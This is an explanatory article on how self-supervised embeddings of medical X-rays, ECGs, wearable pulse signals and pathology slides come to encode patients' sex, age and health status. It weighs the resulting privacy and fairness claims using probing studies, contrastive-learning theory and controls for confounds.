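# Sex, Age and Health Status in Self-Supervised Embeddings: Privacy and Fairness Risks

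## What embeddings are and which risks are in dispute

An embedding is a list of numbers that a trained model produces from an input such as an image, a heart recording, a voice clip or a paragraph of text. Some researchers call it a "representation". Similar inputs get similar lists, so other software can use the list instead of the original input. Many embedding models are trained by self-supervised learning, which uses unlabelled data and a task made from the data itself. This training includes no labels for sex, age or conditions such as heart failure, but simple classifiers can often infer them from the embeddings. The disputed risks are that this exposes people to unwanted inferences and that it makes the systems developers build on embeddings unfair.

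A hospital with a large archive of chest X-rays may want outside teams to build a detector for pneumothorax, or collapsed lung, but would rather not share the images. It can instead send an embedding of each X-ray, with a label for whether the lung had collapsed. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) analyses such a release, in which the hospital also wants to hide whether each X-ray shows a chest tube, the drain that doctors insert to let trapped air out of the chest. A tube reveals that the patient had an invasive treatment, and the outside teams need only the diagnosis.

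### How an X-ray becomes an embedding

The model that produces the embedding is called an encoder. The hospital might pick RAD-DINO, which Pérez-García, Sharma and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring scalable medical image encoders beyond text supervision*, trained on 838,000 medical images without any radiology reports. RAD-DINO is a vision transformer, a network that cuts a picture into small square patches and computes a list of numbers for each. Over many layers, the network mixes information between the patches and collects a summary of the whole picture in one extra list. People usually call this summary the embedding, and in RAD-DINO it has 768 numbers. The individual numbers have no assigned meanings, and a fact such as age is typically spread over many of them.

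An embedding loses some of the image's detail. A nodule a few millimetres across may vanish, which is the concern of Muthyala, Yin and colleagues (2026) in *Frozen Foundation-Model Embeddings Discard Small-Lesion Signal in Chest Radiography*. But the embedding may still not be anonymous, because the build of the chest covers most of the image, while the nodule covers only a tiny part.

After training, developers often freeze the encoder, so its weights no longer change. The hospital runs every X-ray through it once and keeps the embeddings. An outside team then uses the embeddings and their labels to train a small classifier, known as a head. The simplest kind, a linear head, multiplies each of the 768 numbers in an embedding by a weight, adds up the products and a constant, and treats the total as a score for collapsed lung (pneumothorax). The team fits 769 numbers, while the encoder has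 tens of millions. Another team interested in fractures can fit its own 769 using the same embeddings. Google's documentation for a similar model, *CXR Foundation*, suggests heads for fracture, pneumothorax, image quality, the body part in view and misplaced tubes, all using the same embedding.

An encoder that developers reuse in this way is called a foundation model, which is a large model pre-trained on broad data that serves many tasks. In *Fair Foundation Models for Medical Image Analysis*, Queiroz, Carlos and colleagues (2025) explain that these models appeal to medicine because they reduce the need for labels, which are slow and expensive to get from doctors. Self-supervised training needs no labels, and the heads added later need few. Sometimes the people who build the heads have no direct access to the encoder. In *Risk of Bias in Chest Radiography Deep Learning Foundation Models*,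 Glocker, Jones and colleagues (2023) could use the encoder only through a programming interface that took in images and returned embeddings, so they could not retrain it. Every downstream team inherits whatever such an encoder puts into its embeddings.

### Why hospitals share and store embeddings

Size is probably the strongest reason for using embeddings instead of images. A greyscale image of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels takes up about a megabyte at one byte per pixel, while an embedding of 768 numbers takes up about three kilobytes at four bytes per number.

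A real release gives a sense of the convenience. Sellergren, Kiraly and colleagues (2023), in *Generalized Image Embeddings for the MIMIC Chest X-Ray dataset*, published embeddings for a collection of more than 370,000 X-rays from a Boston hospital, with 4,096 numbers per image. At four bytes each that comes to roughly six gigabytes, which fits on a cheap memory stick. They point out that users can train classifiers on the embeddings without a graphics processor. (Their encoder was not self-supervised, since its training used labels for normal and abnormal X-rays, but the hospital in the example would share its files in much the same way.)

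Search is another reason to share embeddings, and it also involves storing them. A vector database holds embeddings and finds the ones closest to a query. In Google's description of this use for its own model, a user types a description, and the software turns it into an embedding and ranks the stored X-rays by their distance from it. A hospital that runs such an index keeps the embeddings for as long as it offers the search.

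Whether embeddings protect privacy is in dispute. An embedding contains no name or face, and nobody can recognize a patient from 768 decimals. This is little evidence of privacy, however, because a classifier may infer information that a human cannot. Privacy is also a standard argument for federated learning, in which several institutions train a model together without pooling their raw data. *Foundation Models Meet Federated Learning* (2025) introduces one such method, in which each institution sends a statistical model of its embeddings instead of its data. He and colleagues, by contrast, start from the view that embeddings are not inherently private and that anyone who releases them should ask what else a recipient could infer.

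### Probes, AUROC and what "encoding" means

Researchers test whether an embedding reveals a patient's sex by training a probe, a small classifier or regression that predicts an attribute from frozen embeddings. The probe for sex has the same form as the head for collapsed lung but is trained on different labels. Researchers fit the probe on some patients and test it on others, so that it can't succeed by memorizing the answers.

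The usual score for a probe is the AUROC, short for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve". It is the chance that the probe scores a random positive case above a random negative one, with a tie counting as half:

AUROC = P(positive scores higher) + ½ · P(the two scores are equal)

Suppose a probe for "female" gives three women the scores 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and four men the scores 0.6, 0.4, 0.2 and 0.1. The AUROC is the share of the twelve woman-man pairs in which the woman scores higher, with a tie counted as half. The women at 0.9 and 0.7 outscore all four men, which makes eight pairs. The woman at 0.4 outscores two men and ties with one, which adds two and a half. The AUROC is therefore 10.5 / 12, or 0.875. Guessing would give 0.5 and perfect ranking 1.0.

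AUROC measures ranking, so a probe with a high AUROC can still be wrong about most of the people it flags when a diagnosis is rare. If 10 of 1,000 patients have a condition, a probe with an AUROC of about 0.9 might flag 8 of them and also 150 of the other 990. Only about one in twenty of the flagged patients would have the condition. This problem hardly matters for sex, because the groups are close to equal in size.

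Parikh, Petersen and colleagues (2026), in *Is invariance all you need for algorithmic fairness?*, define encoding as most of this literature does, at least implicitly. A model encodes an attribute if a classifier, or probe, can predict the attribute from the embedding better than chance. They caution that the result depends on the dataset as well as the model, so age, for instance, will be hard to predict in a study where everyone is between 60 and 65. They also caution that a model can encode an attribute without any later prediction using it. In addition, a linear probe's failure to predict an attribute doesn't show that the attribute isn't encoded, because a more flexible probe may still succeed.

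### What the privacy claim needs

The privacy claim is that someone who holds a patient's embedding can learn a fact the hospital withheld about that patient. For this to be possible, the embedding must encode the fact, but several other conditions must also hold.

Inferring a fact about a patient from an embedding is a privacy risk only if the recipient doesn't already know that fact. In the Boston release, each file is named with an image identifier that links the embedding to the rest of the hospital database. A researcher with access to that database gains nothing by guessing a patient's sex from 4,096 numbers, because the record already states it. The example hospital sends only embeddings and diagnoses, so a recipient there would learn something new from the guess. The harm also depends on which fact is inferred. A patient may not mind a stranger inferring her sex, but may mind very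 much if the stranger can infer a psychiatric diagnosis or an infection that carries stigma.

The holder also needs some embeddings with known answers to train the probe, but these are not hard to get. In a scenario from He and colleagues, a participating hospital looks up which of its own patients had chest tubes, trains the probe on their embeddings and applies it to everyone else's. The holder must also be able to link the result to a person. Learning that the patient in row 5,112 had a chest tube harms no one until the holder can identify that patient, either through other records or by already knowing whose embedding it is.

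The least obvious requirement is that the embedding must reveal something beyond what the hospital meant to disclose. Doctors put in chest tubes largely because lungs collapse, so the diagnosis alone is good evidence of a tube. Suppose 90% of patients with a tube carry the label "collapsed lung", against 10% of those without. A recipient who ignores the embeddings and guesses "tube" for everyone with that label already gets an AUROC of 0.5 + (0.9 − 0.1) / 2 = 0.9. He and colleagues call this imputation and treat it as permitted, because the hospital authorised the task. They count as leakage anything the embedding reveals about tubes among patients with the same diagnosis. This seems the right comparison for a release with a stated purpose. A high AUROC for a health attribute is weak evidence of leakage unless one knows how much of it the permitted label alone would have supplied.

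### What the fairness claim needs

The fairness claim has two versions. One is that a later classifier may use the attribute to make its predictions, and the other is that the classifier may perform worse for some groups. The two are often made together, but each step in the reasoning that connects them needs its own evidence. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Encoding Versus Linear Use of Patient Characteristics in Chest X-Ray Foundation Models*, describe the usual reasoning: the model encodes sex, the encoded sex biases the prediction, and the biased prediction produces a gap between men and women.

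An embedding can encode an attribute that the detector doesn't use. Consider a toy embedding with two numbers, where the first measures how far the edge of the lung has pulled away from the chest wall and the second is 1 for women and 0 for men. A probe can predict sex perfectly from this embedding, but if the detector's score is three times the first number plus zero times the second, the detector makes no use of sex. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *The Limits of Fair Medical Imaging AI In The Wild*, likewise caution that encoding in real medical models doesn't by itself imply a fairness violation, since the model may not use the information. To test for use, Kim and colleagues remove the part of the embedding from which a linear model can predict the attribute, retrain the classifier and measure the loss in AUROC, which they call dependence. Even a clear loss leaves some doubt about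 whether the classifier used the attribute itself, because the removal may also take out bodily features that are correlated with it.

Whether a detector uses a patient's sex also doesn't determine whether it has a subgroup gap, which is a difference in accuracy or error rate between groups. For instance, a detector might miss 10 of every 100 collapsed lungs in men and 20 of every 100 in women. The toy detector above ignores sex, but it could still have such a gap if the pulled-away edge were harder to see on women's X-rays. Another detector could rely heavily on sex and have equal error rates for men and women.

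It is not always wrong for a model to use a patient's age or sex. Lung collapse without an obvious cause is most common in tall young men, so a radiologist who sees a faint line on the X-ray of a tall 22-year-old man has reason to look again. A detector that uses age and sex might catch more cases for the same reason. But it might also use youth as a shortcut, a cue that predicts the label in a particular dataset without being evidence of the condition itself, and miss an obvious collapse in an older woman. The same embedding could support either behaviour.

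Some researchers count it as a strength that demographics can be read from embeddings. Pérez-García and colleagues present the sex and age information in RAD-DINO's embeddings as a sign that the encoder will be useful for wider clinical work, since radiology reports generally omit these details. *Demographic Predictability in 3D CT Foundation Embeddings* (Zheng, Jacobs and Parekh, 2024) mentions that such information could help tailor decision support to a patient's age and sex, but could also create bias and security risks. *Are demographically invariant models and representations in medical imaging fair?* (Petersen, Ferrante and colleagues, 2023) suggests that encoding demographics may even be preferable where it lets a model use the bodily features relevant to a task instead of a social category such as race.

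Parikh and colleagues also argue that, regardless of anyone's preferences, an embedding that captures a disease will carry some information about group membership if the disease is more common in one group. If 20% of the men and 10% of the women in an archive had a collapsed lung, a probe could predict sex with an AUROC of 0.55 from an embedding that contained only the diagnosis, by the same arithmetic as for the chest tubes. To lower the AUROC to 0.5, the hospital would have to degrade the diagnostic information in the embedding.

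### New patients and training records

Both claims so far concern the information an embedding contains about the person it represents. A model can also retain details of the people in its training data, which is a separate problem because it affects those people rather than the person whose data is being embedded.

Suppose the encoder's training data includes no patients from the example hospital. A woman comes in with chest pain and has an X-ray, and the hospital computes its embedding. If a probe predicts her sex from the embedding, the information came from that X-ray, not from a memorised record. Tonekaboni, Fallahpour and colleagues (2025), in *An Investigation of Memorization Risk in Healthcare Foundation Models*, illustrate the difference with an example from models trained on health records. If a 36-year-old has a cough and is losing weight, a good model should suggest tuberculosis.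 If the complaints are high blood pressure and a sore knee, and the model still suggests tuberculosis because this same patient's earlier infection was in its training data, it has memorised a record.

Memorisation of a training image and a general correlation in the data can look alike from the outside. *Do SSL Models Have Déjà Vu?* (2023), a paper on self-supervised image models, distinguishes them by training a second model on similar data without that image. If both models make the same association, the cause is a general correlation, but if only the first does, the cause is probably memorisation.

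*Information Leakage in Embedding Models* (Song and Raghunathan, 2020) distinguishes attribute inference, which predicts a withheld attribute from an embedding, from membership inference, which determines whether a record was in the training data. Some attacks on what a model has memorized don't require any patient's embedding. For example, *Reconstructing Training Images from Foundation Model Parameters in the Healthcare Domain* (2026) deals with attempts to rebuild training images from the weights of a fine-tuned model.

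In the hospital's case, memorisation might matter in two models, the encoder and the collapsed-lung detector. The detector matters because the outside team trained it on the hospital's own patients and may well publish it. Askari and Golnari (2026), in *Demographic Encoding is Not Exposure*, study detectors of this sort and object that people often treat readable demographics and exposed training records as a single problem. For example, a vendor might assure the hospital that its archive was not in the encoder's training data. That would rule out the encoder having memorised these patients, but it would not affect what a probe can read from their embeddings or what the finished detector might reveal about who was in the archive.

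## Why training without labels still captures sex, age and health

An encoder often does better at its training task if it stores a person's sex or age, even without labels for either. The reason is clearest in contrastive learning, a common form of self-supervised learning in which the encoder learns to match inputs that belong together.

### How contrastive training works

Suppose developers train an encoder on electrocardiograms (ECGs), which record the heart's electrical activity. They select a batch of people from an archive and two existing recordings of each person. They then randomly distort every recording, for instance by blanking out a stretch or adding noise, which is called augmentation. The encoder turns each distorted recording into an embedding. Two recordings of the same person form a "positive pair", and training adjusts the encoder's weights until the embeddings in a positive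 pair are more alike than the embeddings of different people.

Many developers instead form each positive pair from two distorted copies of a single recording, which requires no patient identifiers. The choice between the two kinds of pair has a large effect on what a probe can later extract from the embeddings.

The usual training loss is InfoNCE, from *Representation Learning with Contrastive Predictive Coding* (van den Oord, Li and Vinyals, 2018). Given one recording of person i, the model must identify which of the N second recordings in the batch comes from the same person.

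lossᵢ = −ln [ exp(sᵢᵢ / τ) / ( exp(sᵢ₁ / τ) + exp(sᵢ₂ / τ) + … + exp(sᵢN / τ) ) ]

Here sᵢⱼ is the similarity between the embedding of person i's first recording and that of person j's second recording. It usually runs from −1 (opposite) to 1 (the same). The temperature τ is a small positive number, and lowering it makes differences in similarity count more. The fraction in square brackets is the probability the model assigns to the correct match, so the loss is 0 when that probability is 1 and rises as it falls. Training lowers the average loss over the batch.

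### A batch of eight people

If the encoder gives the same embedding to everyone in a batch of four women and four men, all eight candidates score equally. The correct one gets a probability of 1/8, and the loss is ln 8, or about 2.08.

Now suppose the encoder stores only sex, with one embedding for all women and the opposite one for all men. For a woman's first recording, the four women's second recordings have a similarity of 1 and the four men's have −1. With τ at 0.1, each man's term in the sum is about half a billion times smaller than each woman's. Her own second recording therefore gets a probability of almost exactly 1/4, and the loss is close to ln 4, or 1.39. Storing sex cuts the loss by a third, even though the calculation uses no sex labels.

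Age can lower the loss further. If two of the women and two of the men are over 50, an embedding that stores sex and age group leaves only two candidates, and the loss drops to ln 2, or 0.69.

This works only for traits that stay the same between a person's two recordings. Suppose an embedding stores only whether the person was sitting or lying down. Posture changes at random between recordings, and half of the second recordings show each posture. When the posture matches, the loss is again 1.39. When it doesn't, the right answer is among the worst matches and the loss is about 21.4. The average is around 11.4, far worse than guessing. Training therefore favours traits that are stable within a person and differ between people, and sex is a very good example.

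Storing a rare trait lowers the loss less. If one person in the eight has a pacemaker, storing that fact alone lowers the average loss only from 2.08 to about 1.70. But real batches are much larger than eight. In a batch of 256 people, storing sex alone lowers the loss from 5.55 to 4.85, so storing other traits, including signs of illness, can still lower it much further.

How much storing sex helps the model also depends on who else is in the batch. If all eight people were women, it wouldn't help at all. Van den Oord and colleagues tried something similar with speech by drawing all the wrong answers from the same speaker as the right one. The accuracy of identifying speech sounds from the embeddings rose slightly, from 64.6% to 65.5%. Developers might use single-sex batches in the same way, though bodily features that go with sex, such as heart size, would still help to tell one woman from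 another.

Van den Oord and colleagues also proved that ln N minus the average loss is a lower bound on the mutual information between the two items in a pair, meaning how much one reveals about the other. In the example, the bound is ln 8 − ln 4 = ln 2, or one bit, which is the information in an evenly split trait. But using this bound to measure leakage would be a mistake. *Contrastive Predictive Coding Done Right for Mutual Information Estimation* (Ryu, Yeddanapudi and colleagues, 2025) argues that InfoNCE is not a valid estimator of mutual information.

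The speech experiments show the effect in a real encoder. It was trained on 100 hours of speech from 251 people to pick out the next moments of a recording from a set of candidates. A linear classifier then identified the speaker from the embeddings 97.4% of the time, compared with 1.87% for the same network before training.

### Masked prediction and self-distillation

Stable traits can also help in self-supervised training that doesn't compare people, such as masked prediction, where developers hide part of an input and train the network to fill it in from the rest. If the hidden word in a hospital note is "he" or "she" and an earlier line mentions a hysterectomy, a network that has picked up the patient's sex can fill the gap with near certainty, while one that hasn't must guess between the two, which adds ln 2 to its loss for each hidden pronoun. Likewise, the outline of a breast on one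 side of a chest X-ray helps the network predict a hidden patch on the other. A trait lowers this kind of loss whenever it shows in several parts of the same input.

In self-distillation, two copies of a network process different distorted views of one input, and the "student" copy learns to reproduce the output of the "teacher" copy. The teacher's weights are a slow-moving average of the student's. RAD-DINO, the X-ray encoder described earlier, uses self-distillation. Training can collapse if the network gives every input the same output, since the two copies then match perfectly. BYOL, a well-known method of this kind, avoids collapse by updating the teacher slowly and applying the loss only to the student.

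The eight-person arithmetic doesn't apply to self-distillation, because the loss contains no wrong answers to rule out. But the two copies can still easily match on a trait that survives the distortions. The results also look similar in practice. *Quantifying privacy risks in foundation model representations of brain MRI* (2026) reports that a classifier could predict sex from the embeddings of both a contrastive encoder and one built with DINO, a self-distillation method.

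### The Apple Watch study

The best-known demonstration with health data is Apple's *Large-Scale Training of Foundation Models for Wearable Biosignals* (Abbaspourazad, Elachqar and colleagues, 2023), which used recordings from 141,207 people who had joined a research study through their watches. Several times a day, the watch records the pulse for one minute by shining green light into the wrist and measuring changes in blood volume. The team collected about 20 million of these recordings, roughly 140 per person, and 3.7 million 30-second ECGs, which about 107,000 of the participants had taken by touching the watch with a finger.

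Each signal had its own encoder, which produced embeddings of 256 numbers and was trained with a version of InfoNCE. A positive pair was two different recordings from the same participant, each randomly distorted. These pairs were chosen so that the encoder would extract information about the participant's physiology.

To probe the embeddings, the researchers averaged each participant's embeddings into one and fitted linear models to predict sex, age and body mass index (BMI). They then repeated the whole training with positive pairs made from two distorted copies of a single recording. The table gives the AUROC for each version.

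| Trait | Pulse, pairs from same participant | Pulse, pairs from one recording | ECG, pairs from same participant | ECG, pairs from one recording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sex | 0.993 | 0.870 | 0.951 | 0.854 |
| Age over 50 | 0.976 | 0.900 | 0.916 | 0.783 |
| BMI over 30 | 0.918 | 0.766 | 0.797 | 0.734 |

With same-participant pairs, the pulse probe's estimate of age was off by 3.2 years on average. With single-recording pairs it was off by 6.6.

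In the batch example, two copies of one recording share the wearer's sex, but they also share that minute's heart rate and the fit of the strap, and an encoder can match them using any of these. Two recordings of the same wearer from different days share much less, so the encoder probably has to rely more on lasting traits such as sex.

The choice of training pairs affected how well sex could be predicted far more than the training method did. When Abbaspourazad and colleagues replaced their method with a version of BYOL but kept the same-participant pairs, the AUROC for sex from pulse signals fell from 0.993 to 0.987. Changing the pairs had lowered it to 0.870.

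The team also probed the embeddings for answers to health questionnaires. As a baseline, they fitted linear models to each person's age, sex, BMI, ethnicity and heart rate, because a probe could predict heart disease quite well from age alone. The pulse embeddings beat the baseline for nearly every condition and medicine, with a few near-ties such as cancer. The AUROC was 0.866 against 0.804 for diabetes and 0.853 against 0.704 for smoking. The result for antidepressants, 0.837 against 0.658, is perhaps the most striking, since few people would expect their pulse to show that they take them.

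These numbers call for some caution because the health labels are self-reported and the participants are American Apple Watch owners who volunteered. The headline figures also rely on averaging many recordings, so someone who holds a long history of a person's embeddings can infer more than someone who holds only one embedding. The AUROC from a single minute of pulse signal was still high, at 0.961 for sex and 0.850 for BMI.

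Sex, age and BMI are all stable, at least over the two and a half years of pulse data, so comparing the two kinds of pairs doesn't show whether same-participant pairs made the embeddings more personal or just better in general. Same-participant pairs also can't fully explain why these traits are readable, since single-recording pairs already gave an AUROC of 0.870 for sex, far above chance.

### Is personal information the price of a useful embedding?

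Hospital ECGs give some evidence on this. In *Patient Contrastive Learning*, Diamant, Reinertsen and colleagues (2021) trained an encoder on 3.2 million ECGs from about 405,000 patients, treating any two ECGs from the same patient as a positive pair, even if they were years apart. Linear models on the embeddings did especially well at predicting sex. The paper suggests the same explanation as above, that sex is usually the same in all of a patient's ECGs.

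Cavarra, Lovatelli and colleagues (2026), in *PACE-ECG*, tested whether such pairs also help with medical predictions. They trained one encoder on pairs of ECGs taken from the same patient within 60 days, and a second on distorted copies of a single ECG. Everything else was the same. Both encoders also had some training on labels for heart rhythm and signal shape, so neither was purely self-supervised. The researchers used the frozen embeddings to predict heart failure after a heart attack. Same-patient pairs raised the AUROC from 0.683 to 0.731 on the database that supplied the training data, and from 0.712 to 0.779 and 0.720 to 0.787 on two outside patient groups.

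The design that makes sex and age easier to read from an embedding can also make the embedding more useful to doctors. It's unclear whether the two gains can be separated. Cavarra and colleagues acknowledge that their encoder may retain stable identity or demographics as well as relevant physiology, and that their tests don't distinguish between these. A 60-day window also keeps age nearly constant within a pair, whereas Diamant and colleagues allowed pairs in which the patient had aged by more than a decade. There is also no agreed best design. *Finding "Good Views" of Electrocardiogram Signals for Inferring Abnormalities in Cardiac Condition* (2024) calls the right definition of a positive pair for ECGs an open question and explores pairs made from different patients.

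### What theory predicts an encoder will keep

The examples so far suggest a general rule, that training keeps whatever the two items in a pair always share. Von Kügelgen, Sharma and colleagues (2021), in *Self-Supervised Learning with Data Augmentations Provably Isolates Content from Style*, proved a version of it. They assume that a set of hidden factors generates each input, and they divide the factors into "content", which augmentation never changes, and "style", which it may change. They then consider an encoder g that minimises

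E‖g(x) − g(x̃)‖² − H(g(x))

where x is an input and x̃ is a distorted version of it. The first term is small when the two embeddings are close. H is the entropy, which is large when embeddings spread evenly over the available space. InfoNCE approximates this objective when the number of wrong answers is very large. The theorem states that the best possible g contains all the information about content and none about style, except for what content itself reveals.

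By this definition, sex is content in most medical training, because cropping an X-ray or adding noise to it doesn't change the patient's sex. The theorem would then predict that the encoder keeps sex, so it shouldn't be surprising when a probe finds it. *Causally Disentangled Contrastive Learning for Multilingual Speaker Embeddings* (2026) makes the related point that contrastive training alone doesn't make voice embeddings insensitive to demographic attributes.

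The result depends on strong assumptions. The hidden factors must be continuous, but sex is not recorded as a continuous variable in these datasets. The inputs must determine the factors exactly, every style factor must have some chance of changing, and the embedding must have exactly as many numbers as there are content factors. The result also holds only for a perfect optimum with unlimited data.

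Von Kügelgen and colleagues show how the theorem's prediction can fail in practice. They trained encoders on computer-generated pictures of seven kinds of object. The kind of object was always content, because no distortion changed it. But when they used only small random crops, a classifier identified the object no better than chance, and when they combined the crops with colour distortion, it was right every time. With crops alone, the encoder could apparently match the pictures by colour and ignore shape. Similarly, an encoder might not store sex if something easier were enough to match the pairs, so the theorem gives a reason to expect sex in an embedding but doesn't guarantee it.

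Another of their experiments suggests that scrambling a trait during training may not hide it. With simulated data, a regression on the embeddings explained only 7% of the variation in style when style was independent of content, but 80% when content partly determined style. If developers randomly rescaled X-rays to hide body size, for example, a probe might still recover size from the shape of the ribs.

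### Overlearning in models trained with labels

Models trained with labels also learn traits outside their task. Song and Shmatikov (2019) named this "overlearning" in *Overlearning Reveals Sensitive Attributes*, which is usually cited as the source of the general claim that networks learn more than their task requires. None of their models was self-supervised, so their results support that claim but nothing specific to training without labels.

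In one study, researchers trained models on seven datasets, then tried to predict an unrelated attribute from each model's internal embeddings. Using embeddings from a model trained only to classify faces as male or female, a second classifier identified race 62% of the time, against 43% for always guessing the most common group. On another set of faces, the classifier identified the individual from among about 500 people 34% of the time, against 1.4% for guessing. Another model was trained to predict a score related to the risk of death from 55,000 patients' medical records, with age removed. From its embeddings, the classifier placed patients in the correct one of nine age bands 33% of the time, against 16% for guessing.

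Sex and race were almost unrelated in the face data, so correlation between the task and the attribute is not a good explanation. Even when all the training faces came from one race, the classifier could still tell races apart from the resulting embeddings with 61% to 62% accuracy. The features needed to tell men from women presumably describe faces well enough to be useful for other tasks.

Song and Shmatikov use this to argue that censoring, or training a model to hide a chosen attribute, can't always prevent overlearning. In the first face model, censoring reduced the accuracy of predicting race from 62% to 53%, which was still better than guessing. When they trained another network to convert the censored embeddings back into a more revealing form, accuracy rose to 59%. Stronger censoring often damaged the main task without hiding much more. Censoring also needs examples of the attribute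 in the training data, so it couldn't have hidden race in the single-race experiment.

In *The Fundamental Limits of Least-Privilege Learning*, Stadler, Kulynych and colleagues (2024) prove a limit that holds for any method, so the weak methods of 2019 may not be the only cause of these failures. They measure leakage as what an embedding reveals beyond the task's label, much like the earlier comparison for chest tubes and collapsed lungs. Suppose half of the patients have a collapsed lung and an embedding raises the accuracy of the diagnosis from 50% to 90%, a factor of 1.8. Then a recipient with both the embedding and the diagnosis can guess some attribute at least 1.8 times as accurately as with the diagnosis alone.

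The theorem shows only that some attribute must leak, and that attribute could be an obscure property of the image that nobody cares about, rather than sex or age. The theorem also assumes that the input never completely determines the right label, which seems reasonable for most diagnoses. It rules out an embedding that is useful for one task and reveals nothing else, but it leaves open whether developers can hide one particular trait with acceptable trade-offs.

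### Age and income in survey answers

Sex and age physically shape signals from the body, which makes those signals an easy case. Survey answers are a less obvious one. In *SOMtime the World Ain't Fair* (titled *SOMnibus* in its ICLR version), Bingham, Arussy and Aran (2026) took answers to 22 World Values Survey questions on ethics and morals from five countries and withheld the respondents' ages. No single question had a correlation with age stronger than 0.35.

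The embeddings come from a self-organizing map, an older method that doesn't use a deep network. The map is a grid of units, each with its own typical set of answers. For each respondent, the method finds the unit with the closest answers and shifts it and its neighbours slightly towards that person's answers. Each respondent's embedding consists of the closest unit's two grid coordinates and the distance between that unit's answers and their own.

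The third number correlated strongly with age. The rank correlation, where 1 is a perfect ordering, was 0.85 in Canada, 0.73 in Germany and between 0.52 and 0.59 in Romania, China and the United States. In US census records, the correlation was 0.83 for age and 0.69 for income, even after the team removed every column with a correlation above 0.3 with the withheld attribute.

This result is an example of why deleting a column doesn't delete the information, but it is weak evidence about the encoders that hospitals use. Bingham and colleagues tried five other methods on the same data, including neural networks called autoencoders, and none exceeded 0.44. They conclude that the effect is specific to self-organizing maps. Their explanation isn't fully convincing, because their proof is about neighbouring units having similar ages, while the reported correlations use the distance to a unit, which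 the proof doesn't cover.

### The input sets the limit

All of these results are subject to a limit known in information theory as the data processing inequality. If S is a trait, X is a person's recording and Z is the embedding that a fixed encoder computes from it, then

I(S; Z) ≤ I(S; X)

where I is mutual information. An embedding can't reveal more about a person than the recording did. If two people's ECGs were identical, their embeddings would be too, whatever else differed between them. The exception is an encoder that has memorised the person's other records.

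The inequality assumes that whoever reads the recording can extract everything in it, but few people can in practice. In the speech experiment, a linear classifier could use the differences between voices only after training, although the voices were just as distinctive before. Linear models on Diamant and colleagues' embeddings predicted sex and age better than a network trained from scratch on the raw ECGs, and this advantage held up to at least 5,000 labelled examples. Someone with only a few thousand labelled patients may therefore learn more from the embeddings than from the recordings.

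## What probes find in embeddings of medical images

A probe can predict a patient's sex from an embedding for reasons that have little to do with the patient's body. The same patient may appear in both the training and test data, or most of the women may come from one hospital. Much of the work in a probing study therefore goes into ruling out such explanations.

### Controls in a probing study

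Patients often have several scans, and scans of the same person tend to have similar embeddings. If one scan is in the training data and another is in the test data, a probe can match them and copy the label. It will then appear to predict sex even if it would fail on people it wasn't trained on. Researchers avoid this with a person-disjoint split, which puts all of a person's scans in either the training data or the test data.

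Hewitt and Liang (2019) ran a related check on a language model in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, testing whether probes were finding grammar in its embeddings or just memorising words. They gave every word in the vocabulary a random part of speech, so that "cat" might always count as a preposition, and trained the same kind of probe on these labels as a "control task". A linear probe was right 97.2% of the time on the real parts of speech and 71.2% on the random ones. For a small neural network, the figures were 97.3% and 92.8%. The network's high score on real grammar was weak evidence about the embeddings, since it did almost as well on the random labels.

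The medical equivalent would be to flip a coin for each patient and train a probe to predict the result. With the same patients in the training and test data, a flexible probe could score well. With a person-disjoint split it should score about 0.5, because a new patient's images contain no information about the coin flip. A clearly higher score would mean that some patients were on both sides of the split or that the test set was too small.

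*Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions the assumption behind control tasks that success on random labels comes only from the probe. An embedding that identifies each word, or each patient, very precisely makes random labels easier to memorise, so a high score on them may partly reflect the embedding. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), a study of language models, uses a more selective control that shuffles the real labels only among items at the same position in a chain of reasoning. A probe that relies on position alone then does no better on the real labels than on the shuffled ones. Shuffling sex labels among patients with the same diagnosis would similarly test whether a probe for sex relies on the diagnosis.

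If a linear probe can recover an attribute, almost anyone with labelled examples could extract it, whereas an attribute that only a nonlinear probe can recover is harder to extract. A linear probe's failure is poor evidence of safety. When Askari and Golnari removed the linear information about demographics from chest X-ray embeddings, nonlinear probes still recovered some demographic information. But more flexible probes aren't always better. In *Benchmarking Multimodal Clinical Foundation Models to Reveal Significant Demographic Disparities*, logistic regression, a linear method, beat small neural networks at predicting disease outcomes from the embeddings of two of the three encoders.

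Unequal group sizes can make a useless probe look accurate. If 94% of patients are White, a probe that predicts "White" for every patient is right 94% of the time. Researchers can guard against this by training on equal numbers of patients from each group or by reporting accuracy for each group separately.

A probe can also predict an attribute from a diagnosis. Fibroadenoma, a benign breast lump, is most common in young women, so a probe that detects fibroadenomas can partly predict age without detecting signs of ageing. Comparing only patients with the same diagnosis removes this clue.

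Images also vary by hospital because stains, scanners and settings differ. If two hospitals of equal size contributed to an archive, and women made up 70% of the patients at one and 30% at the other, a probe that detected only the hospital would predict sex with an AUROC of 0.7.

In *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences*, de Jong, Marcus and Teuwen (2025) tested ten foundation models for pathology, the study of tissue under the microscope. All ten strongly encoded the medical centre a slide came from, and classifiers could predict the centre from the embeddings more accurately than the type of cancer. According to *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025), the centre was predicted with 93% to 99% accuracy for all but one of the models. It also describes a later analysis of 20 models, in which correcting both the stain colours and the embeddings did not fully remove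 the loss of performance across centres.

Such marks matter most when they correlate with the label. *A Distributional Robustness Margin For Pathology Foundation Models* (2026) gives the example of one institution that contributes mostly cancers and another mostly benign tissue. *Do Center Biases Propagate?* (2026) found that classifiers became steadily less accurate as the correlation between centre and diagnosis grew. The simplest check on a probe of sex or age is to repeat the test within one hospital or on one scanner.

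### Tissue slides from 25 organs

*Health-System-Wide Mapping of Demographic Information in Routine Clinical Histopathology* (Chen, Verma and colleagues, 2026) applied several of these controls to 1.3 million slides from 257,322 patients of the Mount Sinai hospitals in New York. The slides hold thin, stained slices of tissue from 25 organs, which pathologists had examined for disease. Pathologists don't normally try to identify a patient's sex from tissue such as stomach.

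A slide is too large for an encoder to process at once, so software cuts it into small tiles. Mount Sinai's own frozen self-supervised encoder turned each tile into an embedding of 384 numbers. One case could include up to 30 slides and 100,000 tiles. A second model learned to weight each tile, combined the embeddings using those weights, and predicted the patient's sex, age group or self-reported race.

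This second model, an attention model, can extract more than a linear probe on a single embedding because it can learn to pick out the few tiles that reveal an attribute. The results therefore describe what a capable model could extract from a full set of tile embeddings. Someone with only one averaged embedding per slide might learn much less.

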